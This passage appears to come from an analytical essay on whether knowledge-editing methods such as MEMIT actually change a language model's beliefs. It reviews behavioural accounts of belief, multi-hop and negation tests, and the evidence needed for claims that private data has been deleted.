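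This is a good reply, but it changes what evidence the argument needs. Decoding "Seattle" does not show that the link could guide an answer. Recovery experiments can show this if they do not supply the answer themselves, for example when a prefix trained on other facts brings it back. The revised argument depends on what the edited model can still do, which is also where the opposing view starts.

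### Knowledge as what the model does

Schwitzgebel argues in *Superficialism About Belief* that to believe something is to have certain dispositions, whatever machinery produces them. On this view, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, to avoid wearing them, to feel revolted at the sight of them and so on. A being with entirely different internals but the same dispositions would have the same belief. Because some of the dispositions involve conscious experience, Schwitzgebel suggests a separate term, belief*, for AI systems that have only the behavioural ones. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if, among other things, it consistently says so when asked and often uses this information when answering other questions.

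According to interpretationism, a related view, a system has beliefs if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) points out that very simple creatures could have beliefs by this standard.

According to this argument, a model believes whatever its answers consistently reflect. After a successful edit, the answers place the Space Needle in Paris, so the argument implies that the model no longer believes the tower is in Seattle, regardless of what a probe finds in the middle layers.

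Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal a language model's beliefs, because models mostly produce text and an experimenter can't get them to bet real money. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) concludes that language models have robust internal representations, but leaves open whether they have robust dispositions to act.

More recent evidence is kinder to the behavioural view. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one number could summarise a model's responses to many questions about the same uncertain matter, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. For each of 500 cases in three domains, they used 16 different prompts. Some asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision or offered a bet. They assumed that the chance of a positive decision depends on a single degree of belief z:

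logit Pr(aⱼ = 1) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z)

Here aⱼ is the response to prompt j, αⱼ and βⱼ are constants for that prompt, and logit(z) is the logarithm of z/(1 − z). They estimated z from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time (chance would give 50 per cent), but weaker models were less predictable.

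Smolin and Wilder's method would suit edited models, though they did not study any. One could use direct questions to estimate how strongly a model favours Paris over Seattle as the Space Needle's location, then use that estimate to predict its answers to paraphrases and multi-hop questions. If no single estimate fits all the answers, the model has no single belief about where the Space Needle is.

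Multi-hop test results suggest that this would often happen. The weakest part of the behavioural argument is therefore its assumption that a successful edit makes the model's answers consistently reflect the new fact. Its defenders can exclude artificial inputs such as optimised prefixes, much as one might discount what a person says under hypnosis, but not ordinary questions about Picasso's country. Schwitzgebel treats cases of mixed dispositions as in between, which seems a fair description of many edited models.

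### How far should a new belief spread?

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, ask what an edited model ought to believe. An edit that specifies only that the Space Needle is in London, without a source or context, leaves open whether someone moved the tower or it was always there. Language models may also lack a single set of beliefs. A model trained on text by many people may simulate different speakers in different contexts, in which case it is unclear whose belief the edit should change.

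To have definite right answers for each edit, Hase and colleagues trained a small 83-million-parameter language model on sentences about an artificial world. Some facts in this world made others more likely; for example, where a person was educated affected their likely occupation. The researchers used a statistical model of the same data to calculate what a rational reader should conclude after each edit. They then edited the language model with a rank-one form of fine-tuning.

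When an edit should also have changed the answer to a related question, the model gave the edited answer 100 per cent of the time but answered the related question correctly only 1 per cent of the time, down from 97 per cent before the edit. For example, changing where Grace Stone Coates studied should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't make this inference.

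These edits failed almost completely to guide the model's other answers, but the original facts may not have guided them either. The training text stated people's occupations directly, so the model could memorise them without inferring them from education. A fairer test would use only related answers that depend on the old fact in the unedited model. For instance, if changing the old fact in the prompt changes a related answer, a successful edit should change it too.

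### Negation and true-or-false questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that edits succeed through shortcuts. They compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny, meaningless change to an image makes a classifier give a chosen wrong label. Editing also searches for a small change that produces a chosen output, and nothing in its objective ensures that the change reflects the meaning of the fact.

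They tested nine methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 2,000 edits per dataset. One edit changed the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They then prompted the model with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". In other runs, they used the negated sentence for the edit. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Llama 3, edited with MEMIT, produced the edit's target word ("English" in this example).

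| Dataset | Edit "is", prompt "is" | Edit "is", prompt "is not" | Edit "is not", prompt "is not" | Edit "is not", prompt "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

On the first three datasets, the edited model usually produced the target word even when the edit and the prompt contradicted each other. Liu and colleagues conclude that the edit links "Darrieux" to "English" largely regardless of the words between them.

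The way these edits are made explains much of this. MEMIT's edits act at the last subject token, which comes before "is not", so only later computations can take the negation into account. But the model's original facts may depend on the subject token in a similar way. Liu and colleagues' main results do not include unedited models, so they don't show whether negation affects edited facts less than ordinary ones.

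The output "English" after "is not" is also ambiguous. Darrieux's native language was French, so a model that had kept the old fact could correctly complete the prompt with "English". Giving the same prompt to the unedited model would show how often this happens. The runs with a negated edit and an ordinary prompt are harder to explain this way, because there the model produces the claim that the edit negated.

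Wiki-Counterfact is a clear exception to the claim that all methods collapse on all datasets. With Llama 3, the nine methods produced the target word after "is not" in only 4 to 8 per cent of cases. The paper does not explain why. Its text says these error rates are usually higher than on the other datasets, but its table shows the opposite.

In a second test, the edited model had to judge whether the new fact, stated as a full sentence, was true or false. With MEMIT in Qwen2.5, 93.4 per cent of the CounterFact edits succeeded on the usual prompt, but the model judged only 37.3 per cent of the new facts correctly. For AlphaEdit, the figures were 86.0 and 31.2 per cent. All but a few combinations of method and dataset showed a similar drop.

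A model that guessed between "true" and "false" would be right about half the time. Scores this far below half suggest that the model often rejected the new fact, perhaps because it still relied on the old one. A general tendency to answer "false" could also produce such scores. Testing the edited model on the old fact as well would distinguish these explanations. If it called "French" true and "English" false but still completed the usual prompt with "English", the edit would have changed its answer to that prompt without changing the underlying belief.

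Both tests give good reason to doubt that a high efficacy score means the model has accepted the new fact. They are weaker evidence that editing works like an adversarial attack, because an edit's failure to spread to other questions does not show what kind of change made it succeed on the original one. Slocum and colleagues' measure of belief depth is broader because it combines related tasks, resistance to challenge and internal representations.

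### Which evidence supports which claim?

Deleting private information requires more than changing what a model knows. If a phone number never influences the model's answers, the model doesn't know it by the behavioural standard, but it would still be a problem if someone with the weights could decode the number.

Averages are not enough here either. If an attack recovers 2 per cent of the old answers, it is fair to say that the editing method usually removes them, but the people whose numbers are in that 2 per cent have lost their privacy. An attacker may also try a whole list of candidate answers, as in Patil and colleagues' experiments. A later attack may succeed where earlier ones failed, so unless developers retrain the model without the data, they can claim deletion only against the attacks they have tried.

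| Claim about the edited model | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It outputs the new answer | The new answer is the top prediction on the edited prompt and on new paraphrases |
| It believes the new answer | The new answer also guides true-or-false, negated and multi-hop questions, about as well as the model's other facts do |
| It no longer relies on the old answer | The old answer does not return on these questions, and removing its trace from the hidden states affects the output no more than removing that of an unconnected answer |
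| The old answer is deleted | New probes, retraining on other facts and prefixes that do not contain the answer recover it no more often than for a subject that never had it |
| Private information is deleted | Recovery fails for every person's data, even when the attacker has the weights, knows the deletion method and can try many candidates |
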